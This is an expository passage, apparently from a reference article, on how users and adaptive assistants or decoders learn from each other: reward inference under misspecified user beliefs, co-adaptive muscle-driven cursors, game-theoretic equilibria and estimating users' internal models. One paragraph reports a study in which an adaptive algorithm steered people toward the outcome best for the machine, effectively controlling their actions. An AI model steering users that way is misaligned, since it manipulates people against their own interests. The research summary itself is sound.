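(The rival method that did much worse than theirs in this experiment was a variant of the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), which had already warned that a wrong model of the dynamics could falsify the inferred reward.)

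In the grid experiment, the standard algorithm assumed that the user understood the buttons when they did not. An assistant with a stale estimate makes the opposite mistake, because it assumes that the user is still wrong after they have learned. Its inference should also fail, since it too is mistaken about what the user believes. However, the experiment did not test this case, and its scrambled buttons gave the user a much larger misconception than most users would ever outgrow.

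Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) also suggest that the assistant's error can matter more than the user's. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference far more than which kind of irrationality the agent had. For example, a short-sighted agent might head for a poor reward because it can't see a better one further away. An algorithm that assumes normal foresight will infer that the two rewards are about equally good. By the same logic, an assistant could more easily infer the goals of a beginner whose mistakes it models correctly than those of an expert it takes for a beginner.

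### How much does a slightly stale estimate matter?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a fairly reassuring answer. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the mismatch between how the user acts and how the algorithm thinks they act. When the mismatch comes from a wrong internal model, it satisfies

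mismatch ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here Δ is the largest difference between the user's actual internal model and the assumed one, |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. So as Δ approaches zero, the error must too. But the guarantee is loose, because dividing by (1 − γ)² is the same as multiplying by 2,500 when γ = 0.98, the value used in the paper's grid worlds.

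Hong and colleagues got better results in their experiments than the formula guarantees. In a version of Lunar Lander, simulated pilots had a false belief about how much thrust they got from a unit of power, and an algorithm that assumed near-optimal flying inferred where the landing pad was. Pilots who expected too much thrust used too little power and tended to fall short of the pad. The inferred location got worse as the pilots' belief got further from the truth, but a small error in the belief did not lead to a huge error in the location. They found much the same with a demonstrator that imitated the pooled play of 10 people.

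Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they proved that if the assumed dynamics differ at all from those the user acts on, the standard models of behaviour cannot guarantee even a roughly correct reward. Suppose, for example, that an action leads to A or B, and the assistant thinks the user considers them equally likely. If the reward is +1,000 at A and −1,000 at B, the two cancel out, and the assistant would expect the user to act as if neither mattered. But if the user puts the chance of A at 51%, they expect to gain 20 and will act on it. The assistant then has to explain their behaviour by some other reward, which may be nothing like the true one.

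These results don't contradict each other. The theorem covers the worst case among all possible rewards, but the lander's algorithm had to find only one number, the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate agree that a narrower set of candidate rewards might avoid the problem if it still includes the true reward. The lever is also a narrow case, and a small change in the user's belief causes only a small error. If e = 1 and the user has moved on to b = 1.1, the assistant infers a distance that is 9% too short. An assistant that tries to learn someone's preferences in general has no such protection. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice, and rely on a smoothness condition that is mostly unexamined.

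Neither analysis deals with a user who changes during the recording. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated such a user in a small grid with 25 possible rewards, where a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 attempts by the learner, an algorithm that assumed the learner wasn't changing gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. The earliest attempts were the most misleading, which Giles and Chan consider a good reason to let people practise before data collection begins. An algorithm that allowed for learning usually did well, even if it had the details of the learning process wrong. These simulated learners discovered by trial and error which actions earned reward and had no internal model of the dynamics, so the results may not apply to people who have one.

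Practice beforehand can't help with changes that the assistance itself causes. Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa (2016), in *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, point out that most systems, including their own earlier one, learn to predict a user's inputs while the user controls the robot directly, then rely on those predictions when assistance is on. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), some users who liked the assistance started giving only minimal input, because the robot was already helping them towards every possible goal. Such minimal input from users who still want to reach a goal doesn't fit a model of direct control.

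Javdani and colleagues proposed starting with the direct-control model and adjusting it as little as possible until it matched how people behaved with assistance. Because the new model would change the assistance, which might change how the user acted again, they planned to repeat the process, training each time on all the assisted data collected so far. They had built this for a simple grid game but had not yet tested it on anyone. A year later, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) still assumed that users don't change their goals or actions in response to assistance. It described a more general model that lets users adapt, but called it computationally intractable for continuous states and actions. Keeping all the old data could also make the model less accurate for a user who has permanently learned something, since records of how they used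 to act would pull it back towards an out-of-date estimate.

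## What happens when user and assistant both keep adapting?

To keep its estimate from going stale, the assistant can work out after every command what the user now seems to believe and move its estimate towards that. Meanwhile, the user is learning from an assisted system whose behaviour depends on the assistant's estimate. Each is adjusting to something the other keeps changing, which researchers call *co-adaptation*.

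### Two learners on one lever

The lever's user keeps the learning rule they had before, and the assistant gets one of its own:

b ← b + η·[αe + (1 − α)g − b]

e ← e + λ·(b − e)

On each trial, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way toward the user's belief. With this lever, the assistant can work out b whenever it knows the target. As before, the numbers were calculated for this reference and are not experimental data.

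The user and assistant stop adapting when neither has anything left to correct. For the assistant, this happens when e = b, which reduces the user's rule to (1 − α)(g − b) = 0. If α is below 1, the only solution is b = g, where the user's belief matches the machine's true gain. The pair reaches this point from any starting point as long as both learning rates lie between 0 and 1. The user's new belief is always a weighted average of b, e and g, so the true gain keeps pulling b toward g, and e follows b.

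This can take a long time. Suppose an expert with b = 2 and η = 0.2 switches on an assistant that makes half the correction. The assistant starts from e = 1 and learns slowly, at λ = 0.05. The expert's belief falls to 1.65 over the first ten trials because the assisted machine responds less than they expect. The assistant's estimate then starts to catch up, but the expert needs about 60 more trials to get back to 1.9.

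With full correction (α = 1), g disappears from both rules, so the pair can rest at any belief they share. Where they end up depends on where they started and how fast each one learns. When the user moves by η(e − b), the assistant moves by λ(b − e), in the opposite direction, and so the quantity λb + ηe never changes. They must therefore meet at

(λb₀ + ηe₀) / (λ + η)

where b₀ and e₀ are the starting values. The table gives the result for an expert (b₀ = 2) whose assistant starts from the old estimate (e₀ = 1), again with η = 0.2. For comparison, the last column shows how fast the pair closes in on the truth when the assistant makes only half the correction.

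| Assistant's learning rate, λ | Full correction: both settle at | Travel if the help then fails (target 3) | Half correction: trials to halve the remaining gap to the truth, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 5 | about 31 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 4 | about 11 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.33 | about 8 |

With the slow assistant, the expert slips most of the way back to the old mistake, while the fast assistant makes most of the adjustment itself. As before, the loss of skill doesn't show until the assistance is turned off.

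These figures favour a fast assistant, but they assume the user never slips. Suppose that b and e are both 2 and the user, aiming for 3, accidentally pushes 1.8 instead of 1.5. The assistant infers a believed gain of 3/1.8, or 1.67. At λ = 0.8, its estimate drops to 1.73, and the user's next push, a correct 1.5, moves the machine only 2.6. At λ = 0.05, the estimate barely changes and the same push moves the machine 2.98.

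With full correction, the slip also causes a lasting error. If the user makes no more slips, the fast pair settles at 1.95 and the slow pair at 1.99, and nothing moves either pair back to 2. Over many slips in both directions, each pair's shared belief wanders.

### A cursor driven by the forearm

Engineers have studied this two-learner problem most in interfaces that people control with brain or muscle signals. Electrodes pick up the signals, and an algorithm called a *decoder* turns them into commands, such as a cursor's velocity. The user has to learn which signals produce which movements, while the decoder can adapt to that user's signals.

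*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) describes one such experiment in full, and the numbers below come from that thesis. Madduri and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Amy Orsborn, one of the senior researchers, says in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) that the design of co-adaptive neural interfaces had until then been "always ad hoc".

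Fourteen people with no known motor disorders each wore a patch of 64 electrodes on their dominant forearm. They used their muscles to make a cursor follow a target along an unpredictable path. Each person did 16 five-minute trials. Every trial began with a random decoder, and the researchers warned participants that they might have no control at first. Some treated their wrist as a joystick, others clenched their fists or pointed a finger, and some waved their hands about.

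About every 20 seconds, the software looked back over the latest stretch of data and computed the decoder that would have minimised

(tracking error)² + penalty × (size of the decoder)²

The size of the decoder is roughly its sensitivity, or how fast the cursor moves for a given amount of muscle activity. The software then moved the decoder part of the way towards this new optimum. A slow decoder moved a quarter of the way and a fast one moved three quarters, much like λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75 for the lever. The researchers combined these two rates with two penalties, one low and one high, and two random starting decoders. Each participant did all eight of the resulting conditions twice.

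Tracking improved within trials overall, and more with the slow decoder than with the fast one (p = 0.0001). Neither the starting decoder (p = 0.67) nor the penalty (p = 0.33) made a significant difference.

The thesis suggests that random fluctuations in muscle activity affect a slow decoder less, just as a slip of the lever affected the slow assistant less. A fast decoder may also change before the user has time to learn it. To look for this, Madduri estimated each user's *encoder*, the rule that turns what they see on the screen into muscle activity, by fitting a straight-line relationship to each 20 seconds of data. Users' encoders changed less over a trial with the fast decoder (p < 0.001). Waggoner (2026) objects in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the experiment cannot isolate the user's own adaptation.

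Users tracked worse with the fast decoder, which suggests that it was hard for them to adapt to. If it had simply spared them the need to learn, they should have tracked at least as well with it.

Even the slow decoder changes quickly. After a minute, or three updates, it has replaced 58% of its random starting settings, and the fast one has replaced 98%. By the end of a five-minute trial, only about 1% of the slow decoder's starting settings are left. Madduri also tried a rate halfway between the two in pilot tests and found no significant difference between that and the slow rate. Only the fastest rate did harm. This is evidence against replacing most of the decoder every 20 seconds, but it doesn't show that slower is always better.

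An earlier experiment by Müller and colleagues (2017), which Madduri summarises, suggests that a decoder can also adapt too slowly. People used a mouse to follow a target in one dimension. The researchers modelled the person and the machine as two linear systems with a shared loss. Their model predicted that performance would be best when the machine's learning rate was within a certain range, and the experimental results matched this prediction.

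### The user and the decoder as players in a game

Game theory suits this problem because the best choice for each side depends on what the other does. In Madduri's model, the user and the decoder each try to reduce a cost of their own, which adds their effort to the tracking error they share. In the simplest version, the user's response is a single number E, the decoder is a single number D, and the cursor follows the target perfectly when D·E = 1. Their costs are

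user's cost = (D·E − 1)² + p·E²

decoder's cost = (D·E − 1)² + p·D²

where p is the penalty on effort. Each side repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost.

If effort carries no penalty (p = 0), any D and E whose product is 1 give perfect tracking. A user who tenses hard with an insensitive decoder tracks as well as one who barely twitches with a sensitive decoder. As with the lever under full correction, the resting points form a line, and a pair nudged along it does not move back. With a penalty, the pair settles at D = E = √(1 − p), or at the same values with both signs reversed. (There is also a useless resting point where both are zero.) The penalty reduces accuracy because D·E is now 1 − p. With p = 0.1, the cursor moves at 90% of the ideal speed.

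In the model, the pair also converges only if neither side learns too fast. In the case the thesis works through, where p = 0.5, both learning rates must be between 0 and 1. Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix. This condition doesn't predict how well people would do at the two speeds in the experiment, since nobody knew the users' own learning rates. Decoder speed did matter, as the model predicted, but that is a fairly weak test of the model.

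Its more specific prediction is that penalising the decoder's effort should make the decoder less sensitive, so the user has to work harder. With the high penalty, decoders were smaller (p < 0.001) and users' estimated effort was greater (p < 0.05), but the improvement in tracking did not change significantly. So a designer can shift work onto the user without any obvious effect on the tracking score. That could be useful in rehabilitation, where the aim may be to get someone to use their muscles more, but it would be tiring in a prosthesis worn all day.

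Users did not fully compensate for the difference in sensitivity, though, and the cursor moved faster with the low penalty (p < 0.001). With a more sensitive decoder, some users reduced their effort and kept about the same speed, others kept the same effort and went faster, and the rest did some of both. The model does not include a term for users' enjoyment of a fast cursor.

The order of adaptation can also change the outcome. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can lower their own cost by changing alone. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player leads and the other responds. Madduri points out that the players' relative speed of adaptation can decide who leads. If the decoder makes one move and then waits while the user makes several, the decoder is leading. The lever example is similar because the slow assistant hardly changes its estimate while the user adapts to it, so the user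 and assistant end up near the assistant's old estimate.

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) had people play games against three learning algorithms. The person's and the machine's interests were neither identical nor directly opposed. The algorithm determined which of several equilibria the pair reached. One algorithm could steer the pair to the outcome that was best for the machine, and Chasnov and colleagues describe it as effectively controlling people's actions even while people responded optimally to the costs they perceived.

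So a user can make sensible adjustments at every step and still end up with a result that doesn't suit them, as the lever's expert did in going from 2 to 1.2.

### Learning an interface from nothing

In Madduri's experiment, the software knew where the target was. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, asked whether an interface can adapt to someone without knowing what they are trying to do. They assumed that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive, and scored each interface by the *mutual information* between the user's commands and the changes that follow them:

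score = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

Here x is the command, s and s′ are the states before and after it, and H is entropy, which measures unpredictability. An interface scores well if the user gives varied commands overall but nearly the same command each time a particular change occurs. A scrambled keyboard scores badly because people hit many different keys while looking for the right one.

Twelve people used a mouse to move a cursor from the centre of the screen to a target, but the interface rotated the direction of their movements by some angle. In one phase, each person tried five random angles for ten attempts each. In the other, the software chose an angle, held it for ten attempts, computed the score and then chose another, testing up to 30 angles this way. The order of the phases varied between people.

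At first, people wandered away from the target, circled it or got stuck at the edge of the screen. After about 150 attempts with the adaptive interface, they tended to move straight to the target and did far better than with the random angles. The score agreed closely with how near people kept to the target (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The software had usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of about 180°, which reverses every movement and which people find fairly easy to learn.

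This shows that the software can find an interface that people can use, but it doesn't show that an adaptive interface is better than a fixed one, because people had only ten attempts at each random angle and up to 300 with the adaptive interface. A fairer comparison would give another group 300 attempts at a single random angle. That group might well learn it, as people learned a fixed rotation in Kitago and colleagues' experiment, though perhaps more slowly at an awkward angle such as 100°.

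A second trial had only one participant, Reddy himself, who played Lunar Lander by moving his fingers in front of a webcam. Eight adjustable numbers in the interface linked the distances between his thumb and fingertips to the thrusters. After 200 games he could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed. The final interface, which probably nobody would have designed, had no gesture for firing the left thruster without the main engine. He got around this by alternating between the left thruster plus main engine and the right thruster alone, which brought the lander down without tipping it over.

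The scoring method can misjudge assistants that override the user's commands. When Reddy and colleagues applied it to recordings of an older Lunar Lander assistant, which prevents crashes by overriding the pilot, interfaces with better results got worse scores. An overridden command has little influence on what happens next, even if the override gives the pilot more influence over where the lander ends up. The problem went away when the researchers compared commands with the end of the game instead of the next moment. But choosing how far ahead to look requires knowing something about what the user wants, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

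### Can an adaptive decoder beat a fixed one?

Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, proved that co-adaptation beats learning with a fixed decoder, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

total loss with co-adaptation + ℓ·M·√(2T·log(2/δ)) < expected minimum loss with the fixed decoder

T is the number of steps, ℓ is the most a change at one step can alter the total loss, and M measures how strongly what the user wants now depends on what they wanted before. The square-root term is a margin that allows for luck. If ℓ and M are both 1 and δ is 5%, the margin is about 86 over 1,000 steps, so co-adaptation has to be better by an average of 0.086 a step. Over 100,000 steps, it has to be better by only about 0.009 a step.

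The result is modest, since it roughly amounts to showing that co-adaptation wins if it does better by more than chance could explain. The difficulty is the right-hand side of the inequality, which is how well the same user would have done after spending all that time learning a fixed decoder. Rabadi acknowledges that this is generally unknown, although it may be possible to approximate it from how fast the user learns. *First Contact* lacks the same comparison.

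Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under the assumptions of their framework, co-adaptation can never do better than the best possible fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. This is compatible with Rabadi's result, although the two appear to conflict, because Rabadi's fixed decoder can be any decoder, including a bad one. Adapting the decoder would gain nothing if the designer could pick the ideal one on the first day and the user were sure to master it, but in practice the designer doesn't know which decoder is ideal.

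### Fast adaptation or a stable target

The ideal decoder can also change. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* says that interfaces are unstable in long-term use partly because of the device and partly because of processes in the user's body. Electrodes slip, for instance, and it makes little sense to ask a user to relearn their prosthesis each time.

*Online Unsupervised Adaptation of Latent Representation for Myoelectric Control during User-Decoder Co-Adaptation* describes an adaptation method that converged in about half the time of the leading alternatives. After researchers deliberately shifted the electrodes and let the decoder adapt, people moved cups with a prosthetic hand about as quickly as they had before the shift. The shift had nothing to do with the user's learning, so the faster the decoder adapted to it, the better.

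Adaptation can also improve performance over a longer session. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes an experiment in which ten people controlled a brain-computer interface for six hours while the decoder and their brain signals adapted to each other. Decoding accuracy rose by about 20%, but an overall gain doesn't show how much came from the users.

Orange's *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans* quotes François Bourquin, an AI specialist at the company, who goes too far when he concludes from the forearm experiment that "It's the machine that waits, period." A machine that doesn't adapt when its electrodes slip helps no one, and the middle speed did no detectable harm in the pilot tests.

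Madduri is more cautious, and points out that many of the best implanted brain interfaces adapt quickly. Their users have often had much more practice than the people in the forearm experiment, so they may learn at a different rate. The thesis suggests matching the decoder's adaptation speed to each user, but leaves open whether adaptation should speed up as the user improves, to reach a better decoder sooner, or slow down, to give them time to master the one they have.

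Beginners are an especially hard case. Madduri suggests that the decoder may need to adapt more slowly early on, while users are still trying out very different strategies. But a randomly initialised decoder also performs worst early on, so that is when it has the most to gain from changing quickly. The forearm experiment can't settle this, because each decoder kept the same rate throughout and started again from random settings every five minutes.

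### A decoder has no true dynamics to teach

These findings apply only partly to an assistant that corrects beliefs about a robot. In the forearm experiment, the decoder determined how fast the cursor moved for a given twitch of the wrist, so there was no independently correct speed. Any decoder could work if the user learned to produce the muscle activity it required. A robot's response to commands, however, depends on its motors and mass, regardless of what the user and the assistant have come to agree on.

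This changes the effect of a slow learning rate. A decoder that adapts slowly gives the user a stable mapping to learn, and almost any stable mapping is worth learning if the cursor goes where they want. An assistant that adapts slowly and has an out-of-date estimate also gives the user something stable to learn, but the user learns an incorrect model of the robot. The lever's expert would discover this when the assistance failed.

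Users of a muscle-driven cursor can't be tested without the decoder, because switching it off stops the cursor. The nearest equivalent is in rehabilitation, where patients practise muscle activity with a decoder and then have to use it at home without one.

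## Can the assistant tell what the user now believes?

In the last section, the lever's assistant could calculate the user's believed gain exactly by dividing the target distance by the user's command. Real users make errors in their commands, so each estimate is partly noise. Averaging many estimates removes most of the noise, but if the user is learning, the older estimates describe beliefs the user no longer holds.

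### Refitting on recent commands

Suppose that each reading of the user's believed gain is typically off by 0.1, and that the belief is rising by a steady amount r per trial. The assistant averages the last n readings. The noise falls to 0.1/√n, but the readings are on average (n − 1)/2 trials old, so the estimate lags by about half the length of the window. The typical error is

√[ 0.1²/n + (r·(n − 1)/2)² ]

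The table compares a fast learner, whose belief rises by 0.01 per trial, with a slow one, whose belief rises by 0.001. As before, the figures were calculated for this reference.

| Window (trials) | Noise | Lag (trials) | Typical error, fast learner | Typical error, slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 | 2 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 0.033 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 12 | 0.122 | 0.023 |
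| 49 | 0.014 | 24 | 0.240 | 0.028 |

The best window is about 6 trials for the fast learner and 27 for the slow one. But most people learn quickly at first and slowly later. An unassisted user with η = 0.2 moves their belief by 0.2 on the first trial but only 0.003 on the twentieth, so no fixed window suits them throughout.

The assistant also gets a reading only on trials where it knows the target. If that happens on only one trial in ten, nine readings take about 90 trials, and the lag grows from 4 trials to about 40.

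An assistant can gradually reduce the weight it gives old readings instead of dropping them all at once. The earlier rule, e ← e + λ·(b − e), does this. For a steadily changing belief, it has the same noise and lag as a plain average of the last 2/λ − 1 trials. The slow assistant from the last section, with λ = 0.05, therefore behaves like one that averages the last 39 trials.

*LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2024) uses a similar weighting in an interface that gives people information, for instance by lighting LEDs to guide someone to a lost phone. The software learns how the user responds to its signals and keeps retraining on past interactions, and it is far more likely to include the newest than the oldest. Christie and Losey do this because people change how they interpret the lights as they use them. In simulations, LIMIT often guided adapting users closer to the phone than the alternatives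 did. However, the main comparisons changed how the interface learned to choose signals, not how strongly it favoured recent data, so they don't measure how much the weighting helped. The interface also doesn't correct users' commands.

### Reading the belief from brain signals

A joystick command gives an assistant only one or two numbers from which to infer a user's belief, while a brain recording gives many more. In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) fitted an internal model to a monkey's brain activity as it steered a cursor, five years before Reddy and colleagues fitted such models to Lunar Lander play. The fitted model explained the monkey's neural commands significantly better than the true dynamics did.

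Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, took this further with two monkeys. Electrodes in the motor cortex picked up an average of 26 signals from one monkey and 39 from the other. Each signal came from a single neuron or a few neighbouring ones, and a decoder turned them all into cursor movements. Because the researchers had written the decoder, they knew the true dynamics exactly. In simplified form, the cursor's velocity was

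actual velocity = M × neural activity

and the monkey was assumed to expect

expected velocity = M′ × neural activity

The researchers looked for the M′ under which the monkey always seemed to be aiming straight at the target. They also allowed for the delay before the monkey's brain responded to what it saw, which was 100 milliseconds for one monkey and 133 for the other. During that delay, the monkey had to predict the cursor's current position, and the researchers assumed it used M′ to do so.

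The researchers tested each fitted model on trials they had not used to fit it. Aiming errors were about 65% smaller when the researchers interpreted the neural activity through the monkey's internal model than when they looked at where the cursor actually went (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). On some trials the cursor took a roundabout path, as though the monkey had lost interest, but under the internal model the monkey's commands pointed straight at the target the whole time.

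The fitted models also accounted for the trouble users of brain interfaces have controlling a cursor's speed, which the models were not built to explain. According to the models, the monkeys meant to hold the cursor stiller at first, and then to move it faster, than it actually moved. This is a useful independent check because the fitting method assumed nothing about intended speed.

A referee whose comments accompany *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* asked whether the monkeys might simply find some patterns of brain activity harder to produce, rather than hold a wrong belief. Golub and colleagues replied that the monkeys could move the cursor in practically every direction, with gaps typically under a quarter of a degree. This is good evidence that no directions were impossible, but weaker evidence that none were difficult. They also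 simulated a monkey with a correct internal model and realistic neural noise, and the result looked nothing like the real data.

To see whether the monkey's belief changed, the researchers altered the decoder partway through 36 sessions with one monkey. After about 170 trials with the usual decoder, they rotated the direction in which some or all of the neurons pushed the cursor. In most sessions, they restored the original decoder about 365 trials later. Throughout, they estimated the monkey's internal model from a moving window of 48 trials.

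The estimated model moved towards the new decoder, then back towards the old one after the researchers restored it. It never fully matched either. The researchers also kept a copy of the model from the last 48 trials before the change. Until then it had agreed closely with the moving estimate, but once the decoder changed, the two came apart. That copy was a stale estimate in exactly the sense used here. (The moving estimate was late as well, by about 24 trials if the monkey was learning steadily.)

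Before the change, the monkey's belief was wrong but stable. Golub and colleagues think it had little reason to improve because it was already succeeding on nearly every trial. This gives some support to the stationarity assumption for practised users who succeed despite a mistaken belief, at least until something changes.

Most assistants don't have a user's brain signals, and the method failed without them. When Golub and colleagues used only the cursor's velocity instead of neural activity, the fitted models no longer explained the errors. Many patterns of activity move the cursor identically but would have different effects under the monkey's internal model, and these patterns can't be distinguished from the cursor's movement alone. With such data, the method can only find beliefs that scale or rotate every movement in the same way. That is enough for the lever, where the user is wrong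 only about scale, but the method would miss mistakes that vary less regularly from one command to another.

### Learning how the user learns

A window can only follow a belief that has already moved. An assistant that knew how the user learns could predict the next move.

Over four trials without help, the lever user's belief moves from b = 1 to b = 1.59. If the assistant averages its readings of all five beliefs, it gets only 1.33, even if every reading is perfect. If it knows that the user corrects a fifth of each error and sees what happened on each trial, it can calculate 1.59 without any lag. But it needs the right learning rate, η. If it assumes η = 0.1, it predicts 1.34, which is hardly better than the average, and if it assumes 0.3, it predicts 1.76.

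Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, tried to infer the whole learning rule from people's actions. They treat the user's belief as a hidden state, θ, which changes as the user acts and sees what happens:

next θ = f(initial θ, all states and commands so far, the latest outcome)

Nobody can observe θ directly, so Tian and colleagues looked for the f and the starting belief that made the recorded commands most probable. Like Reddy and colleagues, they assumed that users act close to optimally given their current beliefs.

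Each new belief leads to a new best way of acting, so in general a computer would have to solve a planning problem for every belief the user might hold at every moment, and repeat this each time it adjusted f. Tian and colleagues avoided this with a *linear-quadratic approximation*. It treats the system as linear, so that doubling a command doubles its effect, and penalizes the square of the distance from the goal and the square of the effort.

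For a system with one dimension, let x be its position relative to the goal. The user believes that a command u will change the position to x + θ·u, and wants to keep q·x² + r·u² small over time, where q and r are the penalties on distance and effort. The best command is then

u* = −k·x, with k = θP/(r + θ²P)

where P is the positive solution of

θ²P²/(r + θ²P) = q

This gives the user's choice as a formula, with no search needed. The actual commands follow a bell curve around u* with variance 1/(2(r + θ²P)), so the computer can calculate the probability of any command directly. It can also calculate how that probability changes with θ, and use that to improve f step by step.

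The lever is a special case in which effort carries no penalty (r = 0), so k = 1/θ. A user who wants to move the machine a distance d starts at x = −d and pushes d/θ, just as the lever's user pushes d/b.

For f, Tian and colleagues used a *transformer*, a kind of neural network that handles sequences well. At each step it takes the state, the user's command and the next state, and outputs an estimate of the user's new belief. They chose it because it let them avoid assuming any particular theory of how people learn.

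The researchers first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could look up. In one task, the user had to keep a lunar lander upright without knowing how strongly the engine would tilt it. In the other, the user steered a robot arm with a defective motor that made it lag in one direction. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations for each task, during which the robot added random actions of its own so that the user's belief would change in varied ways.

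One kind of simulated learner, the *gradient learner*, changed its belief a little after every step, in whichever direction made the command the robot had just executed look more sensible. The other, the *threshold learner*, did the same but ignored evidence that was too weak. With both learners and in both environments, as the network got better at predicting the user's commands, its error in estimating θ fell. This is encouraging, because with real people researchers can only measure how well the network predicts the commands.

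These two learners would respond very differently to assistance. Suppose one user of the lever learns from every error and another ignores any difference in gain smaller than 0.15. Both start at b = 1 and learn quickly without help, since the initial difference is 1. An assistant that removes 90% of the error leaves a difference of 0.1, so the first user keeps learning slowly while the second learns nothing. An assistant that had watched only their first few unassisted trials might not be able to tell them apart.

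The simulations were a favourable test because the simulated users wanted what the method assumed they wanted and learned by fairly simple rules. The gradient rule is also an odd model of how someone learns about a machine, because it treats the executed command as a hint about what to do. The lever's user instead learns by comparing how far the machine travelled with how far they expected it to go.

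Tian and colleagues fitted the network to data from 12 real users, all with technical backgrounds, who were learning to steer a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. They then used the fitted rule to plan how a robot could teach other people, which a later section covers. They could not check the inferred beliefs, since nobody knows what the 12 people believed. These participants also learned without assistance, so the data are not direct evidence of how the same people would learn while a robot altered their commands.

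Tian and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Neural networks need a lot of data and may fail on people unlike those in the training set. The fitted rule describes an average learner, although individuals may learn differently. If someone has another bias, such as thinking only a step or two ahead, the network will adjust its estimate of their beliefs to fit the behavior that bias causes. The assistant might then try to correct a belief that the user doesn't hold.

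### Separating learning from forgetting

A simpler learning rule needs less data. Cheng and Sabes (2006), in *Modeling Sensorimotor Learning with Linear Dynamical Systems*, examined linear rules much like the retention-and-error equation given earlier. These rules have only a few parameters to fit, but even those can be hard to estimate.

A person's next action depends partly on what they remember and partly on the feedback from their last attempt. These tend to be correlated, because the feedback depends on what they remembered during that attempt. Cheng and Sabes show that someone who forgets more and responds less to feedback can produce nearly the same record of behavior as someone who forgets less and responds more.

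The difference matters because an assistant changes the feedback, so two people who had looked alike without help could drift apart with it.

Random slips in a person's movements help to separate their response to feedback from their forgetting, because the slips change the feedback without changing what the person remembers. But this works poorly if the learning is also noisy. Cheng and Sabes calculate that 1,000 trials are enough to estimate someone's response to feedback to within 0.05 if the rate of forgetting is already known. If it isn't known, and the noise is similar to that in their reaching experiment, the estimate would take several thousand trials.

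The shortcut of plotting how much each movement differs from the one before and fitting a straight line can give the wrong answer about learning, however much data there is. Someone who accidentally pushes too hard will usually push less hard next time, even if they have learned nothing, and this return to normal can look like learning in the fit.

### Who changed, the user or the situation?

Waggoner makes a related objection to the forearm experiment, in which Madduri fitted an encoder to each 20-second stretch of a user's data and treated changes in the encoder as a sign of how the user had adapted. The decoder also changed between stretches, which affected where the cursor went and so what the user was responding to. Waggoner argues that this can change the fitted encoder even if the user's own rule stays the same.

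To show that the problem is a general one, Waggoner constructs two users. One follows a fixed rule, u = E·x, where x describes the target and cursor and u is the muscle activity. The other follows a changing rule, u = (E + Δ)·x. If the changes satisfy

Σ u·xᵀ = E · Σ x·xᵀ

over each stretch of data, then regression gives the same encoder, E, for both users. The sequence of fitted encoders therefore can't reveal which user produced it.

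This is correct, but it depends on how Δ behaves. Suppose that the second user's rule stays the same within each 20-second stretch and changes only between them. The condition then becomes

Δ · Σ x·xᵀ = 0

If the states vary in every direction, the only solution is Δ = 0, which makes the two users identical. For such a user, the regression does find the right rule. Waggoner says that a suitable Δ exists "under finite samples or collinearity", but a finite sample alone does not guarantee one. With two state variables and no noise, two observations in different directions are enough to determine the rule. Random slips make the estimate less precise, but if they are independent from moment to moment, more data will bring it closer to the right rule.

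The argument does apply if the user's rule changes *within* the stretch. Suppose that the lever's user has to move the machine 1 and then 2, and that the assistant fits a line through the origin. A user who pushes 1 and 2 gets a fitted slope of exactly 1. So does one who pushes 1.4 and 1.8, because

(1.4 × 1 + 1.8 × 2) / (1² + 2²) = 1

even though this user went from pushing 1.4 times the distance to pushing 0.9 times. The fitted slopes are identical but the pushes are not. Anyone who checked how well the line fitted would see that it missed both of the second user's pushes. Waggoner calls the two constructed users "observationally equivalent", but in a case like this they are equivalent only to someone who looks at nothing except the fitted encoders. In practice, noise could hide the difference.

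An assistant can also mistake a change in targets for learning if the user's rule is not a straight line. Suppose a user believes the gain is 1 but never pushes the lever further than 2, perhaps because it gets stiff. For targets at 1 and 2, they push 1 and 2, and the fitted slope is 1. For targets at 2 and 4, they push 2 both times, and the slope drops to 0.6. An assistant that assumed a straight line would infer that the user's believed gain had risen from 1 to 1.67, although they had learned nothing.

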